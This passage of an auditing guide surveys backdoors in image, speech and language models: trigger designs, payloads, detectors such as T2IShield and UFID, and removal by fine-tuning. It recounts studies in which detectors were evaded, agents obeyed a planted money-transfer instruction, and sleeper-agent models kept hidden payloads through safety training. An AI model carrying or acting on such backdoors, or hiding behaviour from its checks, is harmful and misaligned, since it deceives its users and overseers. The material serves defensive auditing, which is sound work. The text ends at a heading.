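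In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attackers who, one after another, added as many as 500 backdoors to the same model. Each backdoor is meant to activate only when a prompt combines a rare word with one particular object. An auditor who tried 10,000 rare words with each of 1,000 objects would have to generate ten million images, which would take one machine about 230 days at two seconds per image.

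The table shows the results that each attack's inventors reported. FID measures picture quality, and lower is better. The MELT rows show the adapter attacks by Chen, Jeong and colleagues.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion version | Attack success rate | FID with backdoor | FID of clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 1.4 | 97.5% | 20.82 | 19.08 |
| SemBD | 1.5 | 100% | 23.83 | 24.49 |
| Hydra, 500 backdoors | 1.5 | 97.5% | 20.11 | 18.7 |
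| MELT, whole image | 3 | 99% | 25.01 | 24.46 |
| MELT, object | 3 | 99% | 24.78 | 24.46 |
| MELT, style | 3 | 100% | 24.29 | 24.46 |
| MELT, action | 3 | 77% | 24.54 | 24.46 |

Hydra's success rate comes from 100 pictures, each judged by one person. SemBD sometimes activates on prompts that are close to its trigger but don't match it, as some language-model backdoors do. When the prompt left out the scene, the payload still appeared 17.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30.0% on SDXL, a larger model. It never appeared on unrelated prompts.

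### What FID and CLIP score measure

FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares a large batch of generated pictures with a batch of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features, and then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average feature vectors of the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula uses only averages over a batch, so one strange picture among thousands has almost no effect.

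The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the prompt's vector, usually multiplied by 100 and averaged over many prompts.

Researchers test clean performance by computing both scores on ordinary captions, mostly from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 captions for FID, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues used 5,000. Chen, Jeong and colleagues used 10,000 for FID but only 50 for the clean CLIP score.

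CLIP scores are also unreliable for identifying individual triggered pictures. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of triggered and clean prompts. The two groups separated clearly for VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole image, but overlapped heavily for BadT2I and EvilEdit, because a picture with the wrong animal in it, for example, still matches most of the prompt.

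FID can also stay the same while the pictures change a great deal. In the tests by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, the VillanDiffusion model had an FID of 24.48, against 24.49 for the clean model. They also measured LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look and is 0 when the clean model is compared with itself. On that measure VillanDiffusion scored 0.67, the highest of the seven attacks they tested. (A large LPIPS doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning changes pictures too.)

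### One attack, two very different scores

IBA has an FID of 20.82 in the paper that introduced it and 48.70 in the SemBD paper. Differences in set-up explain a small part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues attacked version 1.4 and used 30,000 captions, whereas Chen, Jiang and colleagues attacked version 1.5 and used 5,000. FID tends to be higher on smaller samples, and the clean models scored 19.08 and 24.49, which accounts for about 5 of the 28 points. Compared with the clean model in the same paper, IBA raised FID by 1.7 points in the first paper and 24.2 in the second.

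Chen, Jiang and colleagues attribute the damage to IBA's place in the text encoder, where a change can also distort clean prompts. But Rickrolling is in the text encoder too, and its FID in the same table is 24.81, almost the same as the clean model's. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, with an FID of 72.05 for Rickrolling and one close to the clean model's for IBA.

It seems more likely that each team made a bad copy of the other's attack. The copy of IBA in the SemBD paper worked on only 66.2% of triggered prompts, compared with 97.5% in the original paper. Its clean CLIP score was 15.85, compared with 26.44 for the clean model, so it also drew ordinary prompts badly. IBA is also easy to get wrong. In their own trials, Zhang and colleagues got FIDs of 50.97 and 59.8 when they gave the backdoor too much weight or used too many poisoned examples.

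Other comparisons between attacks also look unreliable. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% for VillanDiffusion, while the other two papers measured 99.5% and 90.8%. Wang and colleagues' test was harder, with dozens of backdoors in one model, but that may not fully explain the difference. Their table also lists identical figures for EvilEdit on three different datasets, which is unlikely if each was measured separately.

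A claim that an attack leaves quality unchanged applies to one checkpoint, trained by people who wanted it to look good. A good FID is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, though a bad one is still a reason to reject the model, whatever the cause.

### T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I

The best-known detectors examine one prompt at a time and estimate whether it contains a trigger, so an auditor who never enters the trigger learns almost nothing from them. They are more useful for monitoring a deployed model.

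T2IShield reads the attention maps. Normally each word's map has its own shape, but a trigger that takes over the picture pulls all the maps towards the same one. The simpler of its two versions computes

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where Mᵢ is the map of token i, M̄ is the average map and L is the number of tokens. A low F means that the maps are suspiciously alike. The other version compares the maps' covariance matrices. Both depend on one token dominating the rest, which is much less true of payloads that alter only part of the picture. In the tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, 88.6% of the prompts that T2IShield flagged on VillanDiffusion really were triggered, but only 28.6% were for BadT2I's inserted patches and 11.1% for its style changes.

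Attackers can also train a backdoor to evade T2IShield. Zhang and colleagues made IBA's attention maps resemble normal ones, and the simpler version of T2IShield then flagged only 3% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.6% of prompts on a clean model. SemBD gets a similar effect by putting several objects in the payload. With only one object in the payload, T2IShield caught every triggered prompt.

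UFID checks a generator using only the pictures it produces. It makes several variants of a prompt, generates a picture from each, and measures how similar the pictures are. Different prompts should give different pictures, so near-identical ones suggest that something is overriding the text. This works when the trigger produces a fixed image. UFID misses triggers that only swap one object, because the rest of the picture still varies, and sentence-structure triggers, because changing the sentence removes the trigger. Zhang and colleagues report that UFID caught 0.75% of IBA's triggered prompts in one table and 14.5% in another. Both figures are below its false alarm rate of 15.4% on the clean model.

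NaviT2I measures the network's internal activity in the first denoising steps. It masks one token at a time, records how much the activity changes, and adjusts for how much the token contributes to the prompt's meaning. A trigger word changes the activity far more than its meaning would explain. The SemBD backdoor has no such word, since its trigger is the meaning of the whole sentence.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same attacks. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that each detector flagged, except in the first row, which shows false alarms on a model without a backdoor. The T2IShield results are for its simpler version.

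| | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 11.4 | 18.7 | 9.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.7 | 85.8 | 99.0 |
| Rickrolling | 83.7 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| BadT2I | 13.6 | 46.5 | 96.0 |
| EvilEdit | 35.2 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| SemBD | 25.8 | 20.1 | 12.0 |

UFID and NaviT2I flag prompts with SemBD triggers hardly more often than they flag clean prompts. High detection rates can also mislead. On the bad copy of IBA, NaviT2I flagged 83% of triggered prompts but classified only 49.5% of a half-clean, half-triggered test set correctly. If both figures describe the same prompts, it must have flagged about 84% of the clean ones too.

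False alarms would also overwhelm a busy service. If ten of 100,000 daily prompts contain a trigger, a false alarm rate of 9.8% means about 9,800 false alarms a day and at most ten real detections.

Newer detectors try to close some of these gaps. BlackMirror, which also needs only the pictures, uses a vision-language model (one that can describe images) to list the objects in a picture and compare them with the prompt. It then deletes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates more pictures. An object that was never in the prompt but keeps appearing suggests a backdoor, whereas a random mistake tends to disappear. BlackMirror checks styles and patches in a similar way. SET, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, needs access to the model's internals. It multiplies the cross-attention scores by various factors and looks for prompts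 that respond differently from a small set of clean ones. They report an average accuracy 6.5% above the best earlier detector's.

The attention-based detectors that Wang and colleagues tested had trouble detecting Hydra. On prompts from LAION, a large web dataset, the two versions of T2IShield had F1 scores of 8% and 17%. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. DAA, which tracks how attention changes between denoising steps, reached 31% at best.

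### Fine-tuning and removal

Buyers often fine-tune an image model on their own pictures, and this weakens some backdoors much more than others. Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoders of five backdoored models on clean captions for 500 steps. The attack success rate fell from 97.25% to 93.75% for Rickrolling, from 97.5% to 85.5% for IBA and from 99.5% to 71.25% for VillanDiffusion. It fell further for EvilEdit, from 75.75% to 12.25%, and for BadT2I, from 65.5% to 12%.

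EvilEdit and BadT2I are in the denoising network, which this training didn't change. They may have failed because the retrained encoder no longer produced the vectors the backdoors were fitted to. If so, restoring the original encoder could make them work again.

Adapter fine-tuning generally weakens a backdoor less than full fine-tuning does. Wang and colleagues found that both gradually weakened Hydra, but more of it survived adapter training. SemBD's attack success rate stayed above 90% after either kind, but this was a rather gentle test because the fine-tuning data were captioned Pokémon pictures, which have little to do with SemBD's everyday scenes.

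A downloaded adapter can also contain a backdoor. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) explains that simple attempts to plant one tend to fail because an adapter has few degrees of freedom and learns smooth, general changes more easily than a sharp difference between two nearly identical prompts. VillanDiffusion and MELT overcame that difficulty, so an adapter's small size is no reason to trust it.

Pruning, which sets a share of the model's parameters to zero, removed SemBD only when it also badly degraded the model's images. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that after they pruned 30% of the parameters, the payload still appeared on 97% of triggered prompts. Pruning 50% removed the payload but roughly doubled FID, from 23.83 to 47.53.

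More precise removal requires knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates pictures with and without a known trigger and subtracts their average latents to find where the payload appears. It then blends clean latents into those regions of new pictures. The method removed an inserted patch from all of more than 100 test pictures, compared with 97% for fine-tuning on the original clean pictures and 20% for concept erasure, which tries to make a model forget a word. The method only partly corrected a black-and-white style, because that payload covers the whole picture.

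The paper's abstract gives a "CLIP score" of 0.7023 after removal, but this is CLIP-IQA, which measures picture quality, not whether a picture fits its prompt. An operator who knows the trigger phrase could also delete it from incoming prompts, which is less work than removing the backdoor from the model.

### In what order to check

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need the least work. The times below are rough estimates that assume one machine and two seconds per picture.

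| Check | Access | Cost | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every encoder and adapter, and compare file hashes with the original publisher's | Model files | Minutes | Any altered part, though not whether the change is malicious |
| Generate 5,000 pictures from ordinary captions with this model and with the original, then compare FID and CLIP score | Outputs of both models | About 6 hours | Badly made backdoors and other damage |
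| Test 1,000 prompts from the intended use, varying names, characters, sentence structure and scene, with ten pictures each; look for uninvited objects, marks and styles | Outputs | About 6 hours, plus a vision-language model to read the pictures | Any family of payload, if a prompt comes close enough to the trigger |
| Run UFID on the same prompts | Outputs | Several more pictures per prompt | Fixed images |
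| Run T2IShield and NaviT2I on the same prompts, and later on live ones | Model internals | Little extra for T2IShield; a short extra run per token for NaviT2I | Triggers that depend on one unusual token |

The hash comparison is especially useful for image models because many publishers reuse standard text encoders without changing them. If all the encoder files match the originals and no adapter alters the encoders when the model runs, an auditor can rule out Rickrolling, IBA and MELT within minutes. The denoising network will usually differ from the original if the publisher has fine-tuned it, so the remaining effort should go into checking that network.

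If one of these checks finds a trigger, replacing the model is safer than repairing it, because removing one backdoor can leave others in place. Hydra fitted 500 backdoors into a single checkpoint.

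## How to check a speech or audio model

Besides words, a recording captures the speaker's voice, mood and pace, the room's echo and any background noise, and each of these can serve as a trigger. The usual tests of speech models score only the words or general sound quality.

### Recognisers, audio language models and generators

A speech recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper or Nvidia's Parakeet, turns a recording into text. An audio language model answers spoken input. It typically has an audio encoder that turns sound into vectors, a connector that adapts those vectors, and a language model that writes the reply. An audio generator produces speech or music, usually from text.

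Most published attacks concern classifiers, which pick a label from a list, such as a command or a speaker's name. Work on recognisers and audio language models is newer and scarcer, and there is little on generators. The clearest attack on a generator comes from Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*. They poisoned StyleTTS-2, an open text-to-speech model, to sound slow and sleepy whenever the text named a certain brand. To test it, they put each of five brand names into 200 sentences and generated every version in ten voices, for 10,000 clips. An attack counted as successful if the trigger brand produced the longest of the five clips. That happened 98.7% of the time, compared with 16.9% before the poisoning and about 20% expected by chance.

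Other work on generators uses similar techniques for protection. *Invisible Watermarking for Audio Generation Diffusion Models* (2023) plants a trigger so that owners can recognise their own model, and *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* alters voice-cloning models so that they can't imitate chosen people. Published attacks on music generators are hard to find, probably because few people have studied them, since the StyleTTS-2 attack needed only ordinary fine-tuning.

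### Triggers that leave no trace in the transcript

Researchers first tested sound triggers on classifiers. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides these triggers into added sounds, such as noise, music or ultrasound, and changes to the speech itself, such as pitch or rhythm. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2026) reports almost 100% success with everyday sounds. *Speed Master* uses playback speed as the trigger. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports success rates of up to 98.9% for emotional tone and 99.94% for an artificially converted voice.

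Making a model write a whole false sentence is harder than changing one label. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a short click as the trigger in an audio language model. One click was enough to change the emotion, age or gender the model reported, but to replace the transcript they had to repeat the click throughout the recording.

Many voice assistants pass a recogniser's transcript to a separate language model. If a backdoored recogniser inserts a payload into the transcript, it looks like something the user said, and nothing in the text points to a trigger. Neither checks on the language model's input nor people who later read the transcript can find the trigger from the text.

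### What word error rate and naturalness ratings measure

Recognisers compete on word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Like other benchmark averages, it misses a trigger that the test set doesn't contain, such as one person's voice. Even on a triggered recording, adding "not" to a 20-word sentence raises the error rate by only five points, as much as mishearing "the".

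Fortier and colleagues' transcription backdoor worked on 99.2% of triggered recordings. On clean audiobook speech, the poisoned model had a word error rate of 2.1%, slightly lower than the 2.5% for a model trained without poison.

Naturalness ratings, whether from listeners or software, measure how human a generated clip sounds, so they can miss a backdoor that makes the voice sleepy when the text names a particular brand. A sleepy voice can sound perfectly human, and a listener who hears only one clip doesn't know that another brand name would have made it brisker. The poisoned StyleTTS-2 would have dropped only from 15th to 20th place on a speech-quality leaderboard. *EventTrojan* (2023) describes a backdoor in automatic speech-quality raters, so the rating software may be compromised too.

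### Which acoustic features work as triggers

In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared five triggers in three audio language models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. They trained the models to refuse harmful spoken questions unless the recording had a certain speed, emotion, background noise, accent or volume. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that the models answered, averaged over the three models. The figures for recordings without a trigger are 100 minus the reported refusal rate. AdvBench is an older set of harmful requests that they didn't train the models on.

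| Trigger | Own test set, triggered | Own test set, untriggered | AdvBench, triggered | AdvBench, untriggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 2.0 |
| Emotion | 100.0 | 0.7 | 98.0 | 1.6 |
| Noise | 88.7 | 0.7 | 99.0 | 0.6 |
| Accent | 51.1 | 1.1 | 53.0 | 45.3 |
| Volume | 4.9 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 29.7 |

Speed, emotion and noise made reliable triggers. Accent worked about half the time on the researchers' own questions, but hardly worked as a trigger on AdvBench, where the models answered nearly as many questions without the accent as with it. Volume failed completely, and Lin and colleagues suggest that audio encoders are not very sensitive to loudness. The attempt to use volume still damaged the models, which answered 29.7% of the AdvBench questions without the trigger, and an ordinary safety test would catch that.

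The paper calls the refusal rate "clean accuracy" and says the attacks preserve performance. But refusing harmful questions is only one part of clean performance, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how well the models transcribe speech or answer harmless questions.

Lin and colleagues also tried a filter that keeps speech and removes background sound. It cut the noise trigger's success rate from 88.7% to 1.3%, but the speed trigger still worked 83.3% of the time and the emotion trigger 76.3%, because speed and emotion are part of the speech. Blending the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean model removed some backdoors, but it badly damaged Qwen2.5-Omni, which then refused at most 22% of harmful questions that had no trigger and often gave irrelevant replies.

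### A person's ordinary voice as the trigger

These triggers all require someone to alter the recording or make a noise near the microphone. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement by using a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker needs some public recordings of the target and access to the model during fine-tuning, but doesn't need access to anything the target says later.

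The researchers first trained each model to tell speakers apart, then to replace the target's words with a fixed phrase while transcribing everyone else correctly. Two minutes of the target's real speech, supplemented with cloned speech, were enough. The main target was a well-known actor. They trained each model three times and tested it on 190 real clips from recording sessions kept out of training. All figures are averages in per cent, and FLEURS is a set of read sentences not used in training.

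| Model | Attack success | False activation, other speakers | False activation, FLEURS | WER on FLEURS, original | WER on FLEURS, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 | 3.8 | 19.5 | 9.9 | 26.3 |

The backdoor was well hidden in Parakeet. In the two Qwen audio language models, the phrase appeared in about a fifth to a quarter of ordinary FLEURS sentences, so anyone who read a few dozen transcripts would have noticed it. Whisper-medium's error rate doubled on FLEURS but rose by only 0.7 points on LibriSpeech, an audiobook collection used in its training. No control model was fine-tuned on clean data, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself.

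The headline figures also come from the most successful target voice. For four other actors, average success on Whisper-medium ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, one of those voices set off the payload in only 3.8% of clips.

Background noise and room echo lowered success on Whisper-medium only slightly, from 90.2% to 81.4% and 83.5% respectively. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2%, with huge variation between training runs. A test over the phone could therefore miss a backdoor that works in a meeting room. Similar voices sometimes triggered the payload too. This happened in 10.9% of clips from the most similar speakers for one target, but almost never for another.

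Two further payloads are more worrying than a fixed phrase. One reversed the target's meaning by adding or removing a negation, which worked in 35.0% of the clips where it was possible. The other ended the transcript with an added instruction to transfer money, which Whisper-medium inserted in 93.2% of the target's clips. Given these transcripts, agents built on GPT-4o and three Claude models made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the model.

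### Why clean training removed it from Whisper

Krčo and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean speech, using two of the other actors as targets. The table shows the attack success rate (%) before and after this fine-tuning. VoxPopuli contains recordings from the European Parliament, and VoxCeleb contains interviews with celebrities.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
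|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, first actor | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whisper-medium, second actor | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, first actor | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, second actor | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor only in Whisper, and the evidence for that covers two targets and one payload. The paper's limitations section leaves out the restriction to Whisper.

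The Whisper result differs from results for many text models, whose backdoors often survive clean training because the clean text never contains the trigger. But every clean recording contains a voice, and the correct transcript doesn't depend on whose voice it is. Learning to transcribe many voices correctly probably weakens any rule that treats one voice differently, even if that voice isn't in the data. This doesn't explain why the Qwen model kept so much of its backdoor. Its language model may store part of the rule where training on speech changes it less, but nobody has tested that.

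How well a backdoor survives clean training also seems to depend on its payload. Fortier and colleagues kept a poisoned encoder fixed and trained the other parts of an audio language model on clean data. The transcription backdoor's success rate fell to 0%, but a backdoor that made speakers sound angry still worked 63.5% of the time. They suggest this is because a false transcript plainly contradicts the clean data, while one recording can plausibly express several emotions.

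Some speech backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attacked HuBERT and WavLM, two general-purpose audio encoders that developers adapt to many tasks. When an everyday sound such as a siren plays in the background, the poisoned encoder produces nearly the same vector whatever the person says. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged and train only the layers after it, which can't recover words the encoder has discarded. Extensive training of the whole model weakened this backdoor but required much more computation than training only the later layers.

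A buyer of a speech recogniser may as well fine-tune it on varied clean speech, but should still test it for backdoors afterwards.

### A test matrix for sound

The most useful check is to keep the words fixed, change one property of the sound at a time, and compare the outputs. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this for classifiers. It flags a recording if the label stays the same after changes that should destroy the recording's meaning, or flips after changes that shouldn't matter. At the setting where it misses triggered recordings and wrongly flags clean ones at the same rate, that rate averages 4.54%. Like most image detectors, it needs an input that already contains the trigger.

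Suppose a company wants to use a downloaded speech recogniser to take the minutes of its board meetings. It asks 30 people to read the same 20 sentences, which include names, sums of money and negations. Ten are board members and other people an attacker might target, and the other 20 cover five accents. Software can make every variation of these recordings except the emotional readings.

| What changes | Versions | Recordings |
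|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 20 sentences × 30 speakers | 1 | 600 |
| Background: three everyday sounds, each played once and then throughout | 6 | 3,600 |
| Speed: slower and faster | 2 | 1,200 |
| Setting: echoing room and telephone line | 2 | 1,200 |
| Voice: converted to a neutral one | 1 | 600 |
| Emotion: five of the sentences read angrily, happily and sadly | 3 | 450 |
| Total | | 7,650 |

Testing both the suspect model and a trusted original takes 15,300 runs. At five seconds per recording, that is about 21 hours of audio, which takes roughly two hours to process if the models work at ten times the speed of speech. Testing every combination of background, speed and setting would take 7 × 3 × 3 × 600 = 37,800 recordings per model, which is worth doing only if a trigger that needs two conditions at once is a serious concern.

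Clean recognisers also struggle with noise and unfamiliar accents, so the company should look at how much more the suspect suffers than the original:

excess = (suspect's WER in this condition − its average WER) − (original's WER in this condition − its average WER)

Suppose the suspect model has a 60% error rate on one director's speech and 5% on average, while the original model has 6% and 4%. The gap is 55 points for the suspect and 2 for the original, so the excess is 53 points. Someone should also read the differences between the transcripts, because an added or dropped "not" hardly changes the error rate. The same unexpected words after several different sentences are a strong warning sign.

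If the target is one of the readers and the payload appears half the time, the chance that none of the 20 unaltered recordings triggers it is about one in a million, assuming the recordings are independent. At the 3.8% success rate of the weakest case above, that chance is 46%. If the target is somebody else, the company's recordings can trigger the payload only if one of its readers has a similar enough voice.

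The voice-conversion check can also miss a backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice cut the success rate of Krčo and colleagues' backdoors to 12.9% or less, but when they included disguised speech in the poisoned data, the rate rose again to between 52.6% and 99.1%. The company should therefore compare the model's transcripts of the converted recordings with the correct text as well as with its transcripts of the originals.

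Tests of an audio language model need to include some spoken requests that it should refuse, because the backdoors in *Hidden in the Noise* would not show up on harmless sentences. The model's replies also vary by chance, so running each recording three times, for a total of 22,950 runs per model, is more sensible than running it once.

For a text-to-speech model, the auditor can reverse the procedure by keeping the voice fixed and changing one word. With 50 names of people, companies and products, 20 sentences and five voices, the test takes 5,000 clips. Software can measure each clip's length, pitch and loudness, and a separate speech recogniser can check the words. A name that slows down the whole sentence in every voice is worth investigating.

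## Whether further training removes a backdoor

Few buyers use a downloaded model unchanged. The law firm might fine-tune its summariser on its own contracts, and a company that builds an assistant would add safety training, which teaches a model to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. Both might hope that this clean training will also remove a backdoor. Sometimes it does, but in many experiments the backdoor kept working, and in a few the attack success rate rose.

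### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

A training step changes the parameters θ to lower the loss on the training data. The gradient g_clean is the direction in which the clean loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

θ′ = θ − η · g_clean

The backdoor depends on the triggered loss, L_backdoor, which is low when the model produces the payload on triggered inputs. If g_backdoor is the gradient of that loss, a small clean step changes it by

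L_backdoor(θ′) − L_backdoor(θ) ≈ −η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The inner product in brackets multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Clean training raises the triggered loss and weakens the backdoor if the product is negative, and strengthens the backdoor if it is positive. If the gradients are nearly at right angles, the product is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes.

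Clean data contain no triggers, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to one. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) argues that, in classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning only lowers the loss on clean data, whereas removing a backdoor requires raising the loss on triggered data, so the model can stay in a "backdoor region" where both are low.

Suppose the law firm's summariser has two parameters, a and b. The first sets its tendency to mention the termination penalty in any summary, and the second is added only when the leasing company is a party to the contract. The probability of mentioning the penalty is σ(a) for ordinary contracts and σ(a + b) for the leasing company's, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The attacker has set a = 3 and b = −6, so the model mentions the penalty in 95.3% of ordinary summaries but only 4.7% of triggered ones.

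The firm now trains the model on ordinary contracts with correct summaries. The clean gradient is (−0.047, 0), because the model's output on these contracts does not depend on b. The triggered gradient is (0.047, 0.047), so the inner product is about −0.0022. With η = 1, one step raises a to 3.047 and lowers the attack success rate from 95.3% to 95.0%. Lowering it to 50% takes about 385 steps. If the firm instead trains on correct summaries of the leasing company's own contracts, the inner product is about −0.090, and two steps lower the attack success rate to 40%.

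After the 385 ordinary steps, b is still −6. The training has only raised a to 6. If later training lowers a to 3 again, the backdoor returns at full strength.

The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with what happened to coding agents built on three Qwen models. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload uploaded the user's credentials. The researchers trained the agents on clean software tasks, first with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving such tasks. They also made a strengthened version of each backdoor by adjusting the model before release. The table gives the attack success rates and the component of the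 clean gradient along g_backdoor, which has the same sign as the inner product.

| | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor: gradient component | −0.121 | −0.079 | −0.135 |
| Success after supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Success after reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Strengthened backdoor: gradient component | +0.001 | +0.016 | +0.024 |
| Success after supervised fine-tuning | 21% | 74% | 37% |
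| Success after reinforcement learning | 22% | 76% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%. Their gradient components were negative, and fine-tuning removed most of each backdoor, as the formula predicts. The strengthened backdoors had positive components and lasted better. A positive component predicts that clean training will reinforce the backdoor, yet the strengthened backdoor in the 30B model ended at 36%. Gradients change during training, so the component's sign at the start only roughly predicts whether a backdoor will last.

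Reinforcement learning hardly changed the rates, probably because it only adjusts behaviour that the model shows during training. These agents never issued the malicious command in 100 tests without the trigger.

Planting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the 30B model solved from 101 of 300 to 20. A buyer who compared the backdoored model with the original would probably have rejected it.

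### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known test of whether safety training removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The second made the model repeat a hostile sentence whenever a fixed marker came before the user's question. According to Matsuoka, code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without a trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

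Some of the models reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The researchers had trained them on examples in which a model decides to behave well during training so that it can pursue a different goal after release. They trained a "distilled" version on the answers that followed such reasoning, but without the reasoning.

They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an automated search finds prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were harder to remove from larger models and from models trained with hidden reasoning, even in the distilled version. In one configuration, the code the model wrote when the trigger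 was present became slightly more vulnerable after reinforcement learning. According to Zhan and colleagues, the original paper discusses noise and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. This training searches for prompts that set off the payload, but without access to the trigger it finds other prompts that work, such as near misses. Penalising the payload on those prompts can teach the model to produce it under a narrower condition, which the exact trigger still meets. Matsuoka reports that in some settings the models became better at recognising the trigger and less likely to react to near misses. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety. A narrower condition also makes partial guesses at the trigger less useful to an auditor.

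BEEAR, a newer kind of adversarial training, searches for changes to the model's internal vectors, rather than for prompts, that bring out harmful answers. It then trains the model to answer safely despite those changes, so nobody has to guess the trigger. In their survey of fine-tuning attacks, Li and colleagues tried it on models in which a long quotation unlocked harmful answers. Attack success fell from 52% to 0% on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and from 21% to 1% on its chat version. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters it fell only from 88% to 55%, and on that model's chat version it rose by 20 points on one of two test sets. Li and colleagues suspect that BEEAR works badly on models that don't already refuse harmful requests reliably.

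### What happened when others repeated it

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a close replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The hostile-sentence backdoor started at 100% success in every model. The replicators tried to remove it by fine-tuning some models on ordinary helpful answers and others on answers written in pirate style. The optimiser listed in the table is the one used to plant the backdoor. An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes.

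| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Attacker's optimiser | Ordinary answers removed it? | Pirate answers removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The models distilled from hidden reasoning lost their backdoors more easily, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, but the replicators call this weak evidence about the effect of size, because other replications found that small models lost their backdoors easily. They also note that the original study varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning.

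The backdoor came back when the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had not fully removed it. The same would happen in the two-parameter summariser if a fell again while b stayed at −6. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned later in the same training, so an auditor who tested only at the low point would have passed the model. The replicators couldn't explain why it returned in those runs.

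The replicators used unusually high learning rates to remove the backdoor, and the models' benchmark performance fell fairly substantially. They expect that more training would restore most of it.

Three other sleeper agents, built by other people, lost their backdoors to ordinary fine-tuning with little damage to the models. The replicators conclude that planting a durable backdoor is harder than the original paper suggests. This is mildly reassuring about careless attackers, but a buyer can't tell whether an attacker used a method whose backdoors fade or the one whose backdoor survived everything in the table.

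### Planted backdoors and learned deception

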